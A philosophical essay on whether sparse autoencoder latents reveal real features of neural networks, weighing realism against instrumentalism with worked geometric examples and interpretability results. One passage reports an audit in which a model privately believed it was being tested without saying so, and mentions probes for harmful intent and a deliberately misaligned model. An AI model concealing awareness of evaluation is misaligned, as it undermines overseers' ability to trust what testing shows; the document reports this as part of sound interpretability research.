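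A realist could reject a dictionary that an instrumentalist would have to keep only if it passed every test of prediction and control and was still wrong about the network. Suppose a latent is active on requests for dangerous information, but only because those requests happened to be long in the researcher's data. It would be a decent filter for similar data, but the realist can reject it because it does not pick out a feature for danger. The instrumentalist can reject it too, because it will miss short requests. She can also reject the memorising dictionary, which is useless on new text. It is hard to say what would make a dictionary wrong if it passed every test. A perspectival realist who insisted that such a dictionary could be wrong would be appealing to a fact about the network that no perspective could reveal.

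The two views still differ in practice. If two useful dictionaries seem to conflict, an instrumentalist can keep using each for its own task, as engineers do with formulas that hold over different ranges. A realist has to find out whether they really conflict, because she takes both to describe the same network. This attitude fits Massimi's account, in which perspectival models are mainly tools for exploring what might exist and can advance the search for truth without being accurate pictures of something scientists already know. On that account, each SAE latent would be a candidate feature that researchers can go on to confirm or rule out. An instrumentalist can treat latents as candidates too, but she has no reason to keep checking them once her task is done.

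Realists and many instrumentalists do disagree about explanation. A realist can say that the digit latent works because the network represents base64 digits and uses that information. Many instrumentalists deny that the latent's success needs an explanation of this kind.

### The no-miracles argument for features

The most famous argument for scientific realism, which Hilary Putnam made popular, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks in two stages.

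Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin by treating the network itself as if it were a scientific theory. They argue that networks must contain representations, because their remarkably accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the data. They call the ideal account of how a network computes its outputs from its representations the "ur-explanation". This account has to match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs, because different procedures can produce the same outputs.

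Ayonrinde and Jaburi then put a researcher's explanation, E, in place of the theory. Suppose that E predicts the activations in each layer very well. Suppose also that interventions show that these activations meet the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representations: they carry information about something, the network uses this information, and they can misrepresent. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if E were not close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that we "ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that the ur-explanation is unique.

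The stage of the argument about networks in general gives some reason to think that a successful network has internal structure, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules. But it gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing that structure into features, so an instrumentalist about dictionaries could accept it without changing the rest of her view.

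The stage about a researcher's explanation is more relevant, but it needs care when E is a dictionary. Training adjusts an SAE until it reconstructs activations well, so good reconstruction is no surprise. Van Fraassen gave a similar answer to the original argument, saying that we have successful theories because scientists threw the unsuccessful ones away. SAE training works almost literally this way. But selection does not explain successes that training did not select for, such as Bricken and colleagues' finding that removing the Arabic latent damaged predictions of Arabic. A no-miracles argument for features should rest on effects like this one rather than on reconstruction.

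It also has to avoid a statistical mistake, the base-rate fallacy, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention in a footnote. Suppose that a share $p$ of a dictionary's latents pick out real features, and that an intervention test passes 95% of these latents and 5% of the others. The probability that a latent that passes the test picks out a real feature is then

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

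If $p$ is 1%, this is only about 16%. Any particular bad latent has only a one-in-twenty chance of passing, but there are so many bad latents that most of the latents that pass are bad.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's version of the no-miracles argument, which avoids the fallacy by taking into account how often theories succeed across a whole field. To apply it to a dictionary, we would test a random sample of latents. If half of them passed, $p$ would have to be about 50%, and a latent that passed would have a 95% chance of picking out a real feature. We cannot estimate the pass rate from the Arabic latent, because it was not chosen at random.

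Uniqueness is the hardest part of the conclusion to justify. If several dictionaries succeed about equally well, the argument supports all of them. They can all be close to a single ur-explanation only to the extent that their claims are compatible, so the argument supports at most the compatible claims. Morrison's point about the nucleus applies here too. Perspectival realists do not need uniqueness, and they can apply the argument to one latent at a time. The argument is fairly convincing for the base64 digit latent, whose weaker effect on further digits matches a real regularity in the text. That match would be an odd coincidence if the network did not use the difference between letters and digits.

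### How useful the dictionaries have been

The no-miracles argument works only if there is a success to explain, and the practical record of SAEs is mixed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations of one layer with reconstructions from one of the best SAEs of the time usually makes a language model's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also warned that the usual scores make SAEs look better than they are, because a dictionary that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the prediction error only slightly. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, largely agreed, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

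Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels, Nanda and colleagues then tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about pieces of text. For each question they trained simple classifiers as probes, some on SAE latents and others on the raw activations. They made the task hard by providing few examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, or testing the probes on data unlike the training data. The probes trained on latents did better on some data sets. But when the researchers could choose the most promising method for each data set, adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve the results.

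Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it worked on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. A realist has reason to expect latents to transfer to unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and they did so less well than a method that takes much less compute.

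The team decided to do less research on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, December 2025) described a broader change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work that starts from particular safety problems.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems.

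*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which does not use a dictionary. The researchers train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed their audit findings with other methods. In a benchmark, AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

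But researchers have not abandoned SAEs. In the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a post about a new kind of SAE calls the method "a valuable tool".

Realists can blame some of the poor results on the SAE. In the test on harmful prompts, the linear probe and the SAE's latents were based on the same activations. The probe's success shows that the activations contained the information, so the SAE must have lost it or spread it across many latents. The DeepMind team also found that probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE was losing information. The network could therefore have many features that the SAE fails to capture. The probe's success does not prove that there is a feature for harmful intent, though, because the probe may detect information that the network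 never uses.

But if realists count every success as evidence for features and every failure as a fault of the tool, no result can count against them. A failure to transfer should at least count against the claim that these latents pick out properties the network uses. Plain realists can accept that, since they can give up on SAEs and look for features in other ways. Perspectival realism about dictionaries, however, holds that dictionaries give knowledge of the network, so evidence that they are poor guides to the network is evidence against the view itself.

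The results are also a problem for instrumentalists. If usefulness is the only reason to accept a dictionary, and a linear probe does the same job better and with fewer resources, there is no reason to accept the dictionary for that job. SAEs seem easier to justify as tools for discovery. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher can train one only for a property she has already thought of. A dictionary can reveal something unexpected, such as the latent for base64 strings that encode readable text. A realist would say that the researcher has then learned something about the network, while an instrumentalist would say that she has found a new way to predict it.

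### Two observers, one set of data

Even with much better dictionaries, perspectival realists would face a difficult case from Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991). Dennett counts a pattern in data as real, whether or not anyone notices it, if it allows a description shorter than a list of every data point. For example, a picture of black and white bars in which random errors have flipped some of the dots still contains a pattern if giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions is shorter than listing every dot.

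Two observers, Jones and Brown, see different patterns in the same series of data and bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors when he sets his odds. Brown uses a more complicated rule, which predicts some of what Jones treats as noise, so he allows for fewer errors. Both get rich. Brown can say that Jones is missing part of the pattern, and Jones can answer that his rule takes less work and pays well enough. Dennett thinks that two people could even disagree about which parts of the data are pattern and which are noise, with no deeper fact making either of them right.

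A narrow dictionary is like Jones's rule. It has fewer entries and a larger reconstruction error, some of which the wider dictionary accounts for with extra latents. An instrumentalist could accept all of this and say that calling both patterns real just means that both bets pay. Dennett himself called his position mild realism. Observers don't decide which patterns exist, because someone who bets on a pattern that is not in the data will lose money. But a pattern may be in a network's activations only because it is in the text, and it is a feature only if the network uses it.

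We can often check this in a network. Suppose a layer has an activation $a_l$ for base64 letters and another, $a_d$, for base64 digits, and at most one of them is above zero on any token. The next layer raises the score for another letter by $2a_l + 2a_d$ and the score for another digit by $2a_l + 0.5a_d$. These numbers are invented, but they are modelled on what Bricken and colleagues found. A narrow dictionary has one base64 latent, with activation $a = a_l + a_d$. A researcher with only this latent can predict the change in the letter score exactly, as $2a$. If she also uses $2a$ for the digit score, she is right after a letter, but after a digit her prediction is too high by $1.5a$. With a wider dictionary, which has separate latents for letters and digits, she can predict both scores exactly.

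Like Jones and Brown, the users of these two dictionaries can both benefit, but here a deeper fact explains why. The letter score depends only on how strongly the token registers as base64, while the digit score also depends on whether the token is a letter or a digit. Each dictionary therefore gives knowledge of something the network does, though this doesn't make either one the right dictionary. An instrumentalist who accepts this explanation could still decline to say that the network *represents* letters and digits, but she would be accepting that both latents correspond to quantities the network computes with, which is most of what the realist wanted.

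Large networks are rarely this easy to interpret. Often two dictionaries both predict well, but nobody can trace the output back through the weights to see what each latent contributes. In those cases the realist cannot yet explain why both succeed, and any reason she has given for calling both sets of features real is one an instrumentalist could give for calling them useful.

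## The charge that the view permits incompatible truths

Instrumentalists think that when a perspectival realist calls the features in two dictionaries real, she is saying only that they are useful. Other critics think she claims too much, because if she knows from one dictionary that the network has exactly one base64 feature, and from another that it has exactly three, truth seems to depend on the dictionary.

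### Perspectival facts

The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty made this charge precise in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation* (2010). He uses "fact" to mean a true proposition. He distinguishes non-perspectival facts, which are true whatever perspective anyone takes, from perspectival facts, which are true only relative to a particular perspective or a limited set of them.

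Much of what people call perspectival involves no perspectival facts in this sense. The Mercator map of the world shows the shapes of the continents well and their sizes badly, while the Peters map does the reverse. Anyone who says so takes for granted that the continents have shapes and sizes of their own. Perspectivism becomes controversial, according to Chakravartty, when it adds that perspectival facts are all we can know. He distinguishes two versions:

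- P1: We know only perspectival facts, because non-perspectival facts are beyond our grasp.
- P2: We know only perspectival facts, because there are no non-perspectival facts.

P1 is about the limits of knowledge. Applied to SAEs, it allows that the network may have a definite set of features, but anything we can know about them is true only relative to some dictionary. Chakravartty calls this conceptual relativism. P2 adds that there is no fact about which features the network has apart from the dictionaries, so its conceptual relativism results from ontological relativism. P2 implies P1, because nobody can know facts that don't exist, but P1 does not imply P2.

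Chakravartty reports that Giere, in correspondence, preferred something like P1. Chang's view that ontology itself is perspectival seems closer to P2. Chakravartty doubts that P2 is coherent. Physicists model water as a continuous medium to explain waves and as a collection of particles to explain diffusion. If perspectives shaped the world, he argues, water would have to be both. A relativist could reply that water is never both from the same perspective, but would then have to explain what makes the two perspectives about the same thing.

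The easiest argument for P1 starts from the fact that every dictionary leaves something out. Chakravartty answers that partial knowledge can still be knowledge of non-perspectival facts. A witness can tell the truth without telling the whole truth. Physicists using instruments that detect little besides charge and motion can learn that charged bodies exert forces on one another, and that finding stays true when somebody measures more. Similarly, a researcher can learn that a network uses information about Arabic script while knowing almost nothing else about it.

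Giere argued that only a complete model could fit the world exactly, since the things a model omits may be causally connected to the things it includes. Such connections are probably common in networks, where the effect of removing the Arabic latent could depend on which other latents are active. This is a reason to report the conditions of the experiment, but it doesn't make the result true only relative to a dictionary. Partial knowledge doesn't support P2 either, because a dictionary can omit a feature only if that feature exists.

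P1 gets more support from the fact that instruments affect what they show. An SAE's sparsity penalty, for example, can merge "blue" and "square" into one latent. Chakravartty grants that this kind of influence gives P1 some initial plausibility. But instruments that work very differently can confirm the same fact, as when light and electron microscopes both show that a cell contains certain structures. P1 becomes a serious option only if some results cannot be reconciled. Even then, Chakravartty would resist it by treating the results as one object's responses to different circumstances.

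### Which claims about features can conflict

An SAE produces directions and activations, and researchers infer claims about the network from them. Whether two dictionaries conflict depends on the form of these claims.

Existence claims about features rarely conflict. A network can have both a feature for base64 text and one for base64 digits, even if the two latents describe the same activity at different levels of detail.

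Claims about the number of features conflict more easily, but less often than it seems. One base64 latent is evidence for at least one base64 feature, which is compatible with there being three. "Exactly one" and "exactly three" are incompatible only if they count the same kind of thing. A shop with exactly one pair of shoes left has exactly two shoes left, and this doesn't make arithmetic relative. We would have to settle what counts as one base64 feature before the two counts could contradict each other. Believers in canonical units would count only the atomic features, so for them the number depends on which features are atomic.

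Claims about whether a feature is atomic can contradict each other. "The blue-square feature is atomic" and "the blue-square feature is made up of blue and square" cannot both be true of one network, at any level of detail. But a dictionary alone establishes neither claim. A dictionary may have a "blue square" latent and no latents for "blue" or "square", but that is a fact about the dictionary, and a researcher needs a further assumption to conclude that the network's feature is atomic.

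Claims that a feature is absent also need such an assumption. Leask and colleagues found a latent for the phrase "make sure" in their GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents. Their dictionary with 768 latents has no counterpart. Its most similar latents have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the "make sure" latent, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Someone with only the smaller dictionary might conclude that the network has no such feature, which contradicts what the larger dictionary suggests.

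However, the narrow dictionary's errors give a reason to doubt this conclusion. Its mean squared error is 2.70 on inputs where the wider dictionary's "make sure" latent is inactive, and 3.29 where it is active. The wider dictionary's error rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern, on average, across all 657 latents in the wider dictionary that had no close match in the narrow one. So the narrow dictionary seems to lose information present in the activations, although the errors do not show whether the network uses it.

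Massimi's answer to Chakravartty fits this case. As Potters explains in *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation*, Massimi agrees with Chakravartty that science can discover non-perspectival facts, but argues that our justification for believing them depends on our perspective. Her example is J. J. Thomson, who concluded from experiments that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles. He also believed that electrons were structural features of the ether, a medium that physicists then thought filled space. He later learned that his sources for this belief were unreliable and gave it up. The belief had been justified from his earlier perspective, but it was never true. A researcher with only the narrow dictionary might likewise have some justification for denying that the network has a "make sure" feature, and still be wrong.

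Finally, some claims are about a feature's role, meaning what the network does with it. If two researchers remove different latents, they change the activations in different ways, so they can get different results without disagreeing. They disagree only if they expect different results from the same change, and they can test that by making the change.

The claims that can really conflict are mostly about exact numbers, atomicity and absence, and all of these go beyond what a dictionary shows. A perspectival realist can block the argument for relativism by refusing to infer such claims from any single dictionary. But she would give up too much if she could never say anything about how a network's features are organised. It seems reasonable to ask whether "blue square" is atomic, and in a simple case we can answer the question.

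### The geometry of coloured shapes

Take again the network that represents coloured shapes by adding directions. Call the colour directions $c_1, c_2, c_3$ and the shape directions $s_1, s_2, s_3$, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The vector for a picture with colour $i$ and shape $j$ is then

$$x_{ij} = c_i + s_j$$

A dictionary with six latents can use these six directions. Its latent for colour $i$ has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_i \cdot x)$, which is 1 for pictures of that colour and 0 for others. Its shape latents work the same way. For a blue square, the "blue" and "square" latents are active, and the reconstruction is exact.

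A dictionary with nine latents can instead use the nine sums as its directions, with activations

$$f_{ij}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((c_i + s_j) \cdot x - 1\big)$$

For the "blue square" latent, the product is 2 on a blue square, 1 on a picture that shares only the colour or only the shape, and 0 on the rest. Subtracting 1 and applying ReLU gives an activation of 1 on blue squares and 0 on everything else. Exactly one latent is active on each picture, and the reconstruction is again exact.

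We therefore cannot choose between the two dictionaries by reconstruction error, but the one with nine latents has a lower sparsity penalty. If these were the only considerations, a relativist could say that "blue square" is atomic relative to one dictionary and composite relative to the other, and that there is nothing more to know.

But we can also study the nine activation vectors without any dictionary. One thing to measure is how many dimensions they span. Give each vector $x_{ij}$ an arbitrary weight $w_{ij}$ and add them up:

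$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij} = \sum_i r_i\,c_i + \sum_j t_j\,s_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the total weight on pictures with colour $i$, and $t_j$ is the total weight on pictures with shape $j$. Every picture has one colour and one shape, so the $r_i$ and the $t_j$ have the same sum. This constraint leaves only five of the six coefficients free, so the nine vectors span only five dimensions. This holds whenever the six directions are linearly independent, even if they are not at right angles.

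The nine vectors also have a regular pattern of differences:

$$x_{\text{blue square}} - x_{\text{red square}} = c_{\text{blue}} - c_{\text{red}} = x_{\text{blue circle}} - x_{\text{red circle}}$$

The shape cancels out, so changing blue to red moves the vector by the same amount in the same direction for every shape. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) proved in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that a set of vectors for combinations is a set of such sums if and only if the difference between two vectors never depends on what the combinations have in common.

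A different network might store the same nine pictures as nine unrelated vectors, such as nine directions at right angles. These vectors span nine dimensions, and the difference between a blue and a red square is unrelated to the difference between a blue and a red circle. A dictionary with nine latents still reconstructs the vectors exactly, but one with six cannot, because its reconstructions are weighted sums of six directions plus a constant offset and so span at most seven dimensions.

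| | Network stores sums | Network stores nine unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions spanned | 5 | 9 |
| Does blue to red make the same change for every shape? | Yes | No |
| Can six latents be exact? | Yes | No |
| Can nine latents be exact? | Yes | Yes |

We can tell which network we are looking at from the spans and the differences, but not from having an exact dictionary with nine latents, which is possible in both. The spans and the differences are non-perspectival facts in Chakravartty's sense because they hold whichever dictionary we train, at least if a perspective is a dictionary together with the choices behind it. They are visible even in the nine-latent dictionary, which seems to hide them. In the network that stores sums, the directions of the nine latents are the nine activation vectors, so they show the same pattern of differences. Someone who uses only that dictionary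 can therefore discover that "blue square" is a composite.

In the network with unrelated vectors, "blue" and "square" are a good description of the pictures but a bad one of how the network stores them. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a dictionary can disagree with the features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. Whether a feature is atomic therefore depends on the network, as a realist would expect.

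In real networks the pattern is usually approximate. Trager and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often represents combinations such as an adjective and a noun approximately as sums. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* measures how far such vectors are from being sums, for 49 pairs of words. For a blue square, the calculation is

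$$u_{\text{blue square}} = x_{\text{blue square}} - \bar{x}_{\text{blue}} - \bar{x}_{\text{square}} + \bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{blue}}$ is the average over all blue pictures, $\bar{x}_{\text{square}}$ the average over all squares, and $\bar{x}$ the average over all nine. If the network stores sums, the remainder $u$ is exactly zero. With nine perpendicular vectors of length 1, its squared length is 4/9. A real network may fall anywhere in between, so "composite" may be a matter of degree, but the degree doesn't depend on a dictionary.

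### What the geometry leaves open

The nine sums do not reveal everything about the six directions. We can add any vector $v$ to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing a single sum:

$$c_i + s_j = (c_i + v) + (s_j - v)$$

Two researchers could therefore have different "blue" directions and both reconstruct every picture exactly. Trager and colleagues point out that the parts of such a sum are never unique. They become unique if we separate out the overall average and require the colour parts to add up to zero and the shape parts to add up to zero. The sums do fix how blue differs from red and green. The zero point is a convention, as it is for temperature, and two researchers who choose different ones need not disagree about the network.

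A deeper worry is that a network might store "blue" and "square" as separate parts while its later layers respond only to whole combinations. Since a feature is something the network both represents and uses, the geometry would support the compositional description without establishing it. A researcher could test this by taking the difference between the vectors for a red square and a blue square and adding it to the vector for a blue circle. If the rest of the network then treats the picture as a red circle, and this also works for other colours and shapes, that is good evidence that it uses colour separately from shape.

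Researchers using the two dictionaries might also run different experiments, which could look like a conflict. Removing the "blue" latent from the activation vector for a blue square leaves the vector for "square", while removing the "blue square" latent leaves nothing. The outputs will probably differ, but both researchers could predict both results if they knew how each removal changed the activation vector.

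The dictionary with nine latents is exact only because each colour and shape has the same strength in every picture. Suppose that colours can be pale or vivid and shapes small or large, so that a blue square is $a\,c_{\text{blue}} + b\,s_{\text{square}}$, where $a$ and $b$ vary independently. A single "blue square" latent can only scale its own direction, so it cannot represent both a small vivid square and a large pale one exactly. No finite number of latents can represent every blue square exactly if only one is active at a time. The six original latents still reconstruct every picture.

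Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a general theorem about when a dictionary is unique. They assume that a network has $M$ features, that each activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ of them, and that the features' directions are different enough for the features to be recoverable. They also assume that the features occur in every combination, with richly varying strengths. Under these assumptions, every exact dictionary that meets the same requirement on its directions needs at least $K$ active latents on some inputs, or at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ latents in total. An exact dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ as the original must match it, except for the order of its entries.

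The theorem gives a realist a clear account of what could make one list of features the right one, but it does not show that any network has such a list, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. It also ranks dictionaries by efficiency, and a relativist could ask why the most efficient dictionary should be the true one. The best answer is probably that efficiency is only evidence, and researchers still have to test whether the network uses the features on the list.

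### Is the unit "dog" or the breed?

Relativism needs a case in which no fact about the network decides between incompatible claims. Coloured shapes are not such a case, because colour and shape vary independently, so the differences can be compared. Nested categories are harder, because every spaniel is a dog, and a network therefore never has to represent a spaniel that is not a dog.

Suppose that a network has a vector $b_k$ for each breed $k$. One researcher says that the breeds are its basic units. Another says that the basic units are "dog", with a direction $g$, and whatever distinguishes each breed from other dogs, with a direction $r_k$. On the second account,

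$$b_k = g + r_k$$

This equation rules out nothing, although it looks like the one for coloured shapes, because we can choose any vector as $g$ and set $r_k = b_k - g$. It would still hold if we replaced the "dog" direction with the direction for an unrelated concept, such as Tuesday.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represented categories such as "animal" as vectors, extending the idea that concepts correspond to directions. They found that the vector for a broad category is at right angles to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower category, such as "mammal". This pattern would be evidence that the network treats "dog" as a category if only real categories showed it, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also reports it for nonsense categories made of unrelated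 words, and even for random vectors from an untrained model.

It is easy to see how this can happen. Take three vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$ of length 1 at right angles to one another, and let their average $m = (p+q+r)/3$ stand for a category that contains them. Then

$$m \cdot (p - m) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

so the category is at right angles to the difference between it and a member, whatever the three vectors stand for. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and the method of Park and colleagues transforms the space in a way that makes them more so. This kind of geometry therefore can't tell us whether "dog" is a category for the network or just for us.

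The latents are not a reliable guide either. Shi and colleagues describe absorption, in which a broad latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. A "dog" latent might be inactive on spaniels even though the network represents them as dogs.

Peng and colleagues explain how this can depend on the dictionary's width, using the example of a network with features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has room for only one latent for these features, that latent will be active on all pets. With room for two, the best choice is one latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With room for three, each feature can have its own latent. A researcher who went from the first dictionary to the second might wrongly conclude that "pet" is not a feature of the network.

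In SAEs trained on a text-embedding model, Peng and colleagues found a broad latent that disappeared at one dictionary size and returned at a larger one. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active on 88% to 100% of the inputs in each of four groups with the prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the closest match covered all the "ah" inputs but only 24% to 39% of each other group, and those groups had their own latents. At 131,072 latents, the specific latents remained, but a broad latent again covered at least 93% of every group. The broad latent stopped disappearing when Peng and colleagues let the narrower dictionaries use more latents per input. Its absence at 2,048 latents therefore seems to have resulted from the sparsity setting, and is no reason to say that the broad feature is real at some widths and unreal at others.

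Even if a network has both a "dog" feature and a "spaniel" feature, their directions may not be fully determined. If $z_g$ and $z_r$ are the strengths of the two features, then for any $\lambda \geq 0$

$$z_g\,g + z_r\,r = (z_g + \lambda z_r)\,g + z_r\,(r - \lambda g)$$

This moves part of the "dog" direction from one term to the other. Peng and colleagues point out that the same features are active on the same inputs in both descriptions. So two researchers can agree about when the network represents dogs and when it represents spaniels, and disagree only about how to divide the vector between the two features.

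How a network uses a category is better evidence. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied categories in four language models without using SAEs. They learned to map the model's representation of something to the category above it, for example from Osaka to Japan. They then edited these representations. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they would subtract the direction for being part of France and add the one for being part of Germany. The edit counted as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits succeeded in 67% of cases for places and 57% for living things, but only 35% for research topics.

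These results suggest that the models often represent and use the broader category, at least when prompted about it. But the broader category need not be the only unit. A network could use "dog" to predict "barked" and "spaniel" to predict "floppy ears". Both features would then exist and have different roles, and the claims about them would be compatible.

The best case for relativism is one in which even a feature's role in the network seems to fit both descriptions. Suppose that each of 200 dog breeds raises a network's score for the word "barked" by 3. One researcher says that the network has a "dog" feature that raises the score. Another says that it has 200 breed features that happen to have the same effect. Both predict the same score for any text about one of these breeds, and both can point to the same weights and activations. It is hard to see how an experiment on these texts could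 show that only one of them is right.

They might still differ on other texts. A researcher could invent a breed, describe it in a prompt without using the word "dog", and check whether its vector also raises the score for "barked" by 3. The "dog" description leads us to expect this, whereas the list of 200 breeds doesn't cover a new one. If many invented breeds have the same effect, that is a reason to think the network has a feature for dogs in general, though it could also have features for particular breeds.

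If every such test gives an intermediate result, however, or the network uses both features equally, there may be no answer to which is *the* unit. That would count against canonical units, but it would not make "only dog is a unit" true relative to one dictionary and "only the breeds are units" true relative to another. If the network uses both, both claims are false. If the evidence is mixed because "unit" is vague, neither claim is clearly true, much as there may be no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain. For relativism to follow, each claim would have to be true from its own perspective, with nothing about the network counting against either. The dog example does not show this, because it gives us no reason to call either claim true.

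## Whether naming the width removes the conflict

The simplest way to remove a contradiction between two dictionaries is indexing, which means stating the perspective, here the dictionary's width, in every claim. "The network has exactly one base64 feature" and "the network has exactly three" conflict if they count the same kind of thing, but "at width 512 there is one base64 latent" and "at width 4,096 there are three" are compatible. However, the indexed claims are only about the dictionaries, and a realist needs a claim that mentions the width and is still about the network.

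### From appearances to dispositions

The philosopher Alexander Rueger made a claim of this kind about fluids in 2005. The continuous and particle models of water seem to give it incompatible intrinsic properties (properties it has on its own). Rueger took the models to describe relations instead. In a passage Chakravartty quotes, he says we learn from a model that "from this perspective, the system looks as if it has intrinsic property x". Water can look continuous from one perspective and grainy from another without being both. Likewise, a layer could look as if it has one base64 feature from the perspective of the narrow dictionary and three from that of the wider one.

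The meaning of "looks" is unclear here, since models and dictionaries do not see. Chakravartty thinks Rueger's formula is a step in the right direction but vague, and he replaces appearances with dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt is soluble, for example, but it does not dissolve if the water is already saturated or if a strong enough electromagnetic field is present. Describing salt as both soluble and insoluble for this reason would not show a contradiction in nature, because it is true from every perspective that salt dissolves in some conditions and not in others. Chakravartty also differs from Rueger in treating most of these properties as intrinsic. We describe solubility by what happens in water, but salt in a dry jar is soluble too.

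The same move gives a claim about a network: these activations are disposed to yield latent $d$ when somebody trains an SAE of width $W$ on them. We can write this as a function. Let $A$ be the set of activation vectors, $s$ all the training settings other than the width, and $T$ the training procedure. The resulting dictionary is

$$D = T(A, W, s)$$

$D$ can contain one base64 latent at $W = 512$ and three at $W = 4{,}096$ without contradiction, just as $x^2$ is 4 at $x = 2$ and 9 at $x = 3$. A researcher who has trained only narrow dictionaries can accept both results, and both would hold even if nobody had trained a dictionary.

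A careful researcher has to name much more than the width. The settings $s$ include the penalty weight, the form of the encoder and the random numbers that training starts from. If those numbers vary, the disposition may be only a tendency, like a bent coin's tendency to land heads 60% of the time. The activations in $A$ also depend on the text given to the network.

Chakravartty distinguishes dispositional facts from the "categorical" facts that explain them. Salt's dispositions, for example, are explained by facts about molecules and the forces between them. He thinks we can know a disposition without knowing its explanation, as when we know that light produces wave-like effects in certain detectors but can't say why. Researchers who train SAEs are better placed to explain the dictionary they get, because they have complete copies of the activations and the training program, which together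 determine it.

### Ordinary realism again

This solution leaves nothing perspectival in the claim. If we can know that the activations yield one latent at one width and three at another, then we know a non-perspectival fact, and both P1 and P2 deny that we can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting charge as a collapse into a more traditional form of realism, in particular dispositional realism. Morrison makes the opposite complaint, that perspectival realists claim too little to be realists. Here they claim just what a plain realist would, since plain realists never denied that one object can respond differently to different instruments.

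The Encyclopedia suggests a possible reply: Giere's original view does not mention perspectival facts and may not require them. But that leaves open how his view would differ from plain realism. Rueger (2016) later raised a similar doubt about perspectival realism in general. *Perspectival realism and incompatible models* argues that when models conflict, realism can be defended through relations between the models. These are typically limit relations, in which one model turns into another as some quantity becomes very large or very small. The general claim that knowledge is perspectival contributes nothing to this defence, and realists were already using such relations. Rueger keeps only a narrower notion of perspective, as something explicit in the models themselves. An SAE's width seems to fit this notion, since it is a number in the SAE's own definition.

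In *Perspectival realism and norms of scientific representation*, Ruyant (2020) offers perspectivists a way to resist the collapse. The circumstances that trigger a disposition may only make sense in terms of a community's practices and concepts, which would make the disposition perspectival after all. A realist could try to describe the community in neutral terms, but she would then be describing the object and its users together rather than the original object. Ruyant also thinks it begs the question to assume that such a description is always possible.

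For SAEs, the triggering circumstances are easy to describe neutrally, because they consist of a program and a list of settings, and a computer can run the program without using anyone's concepts of text. The label "base64 digits" depends on a researcher's concepts, but she can identify the latent without it, as a list of numbers. Ruyant's point about changing the subject is harder to answer, because the indexed claim is about the activations and the SAE together, while the original question was about the network.

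Malavolta e Silva, Moreira de Carvalho and Sabadin Ferreira (2025), in *Ecological Perspectivism*, accept that science gives us a relation of this kind. They borrow the term "affordances" from ecological psychology, where it means the possibilities for interaction that the world offers an organism with certain abilities. On their view, scientific knowledge is about what reality affords people with certain instruments. A latent would then be something that a network's activations afford a person with an SAE. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the network uses the latent.

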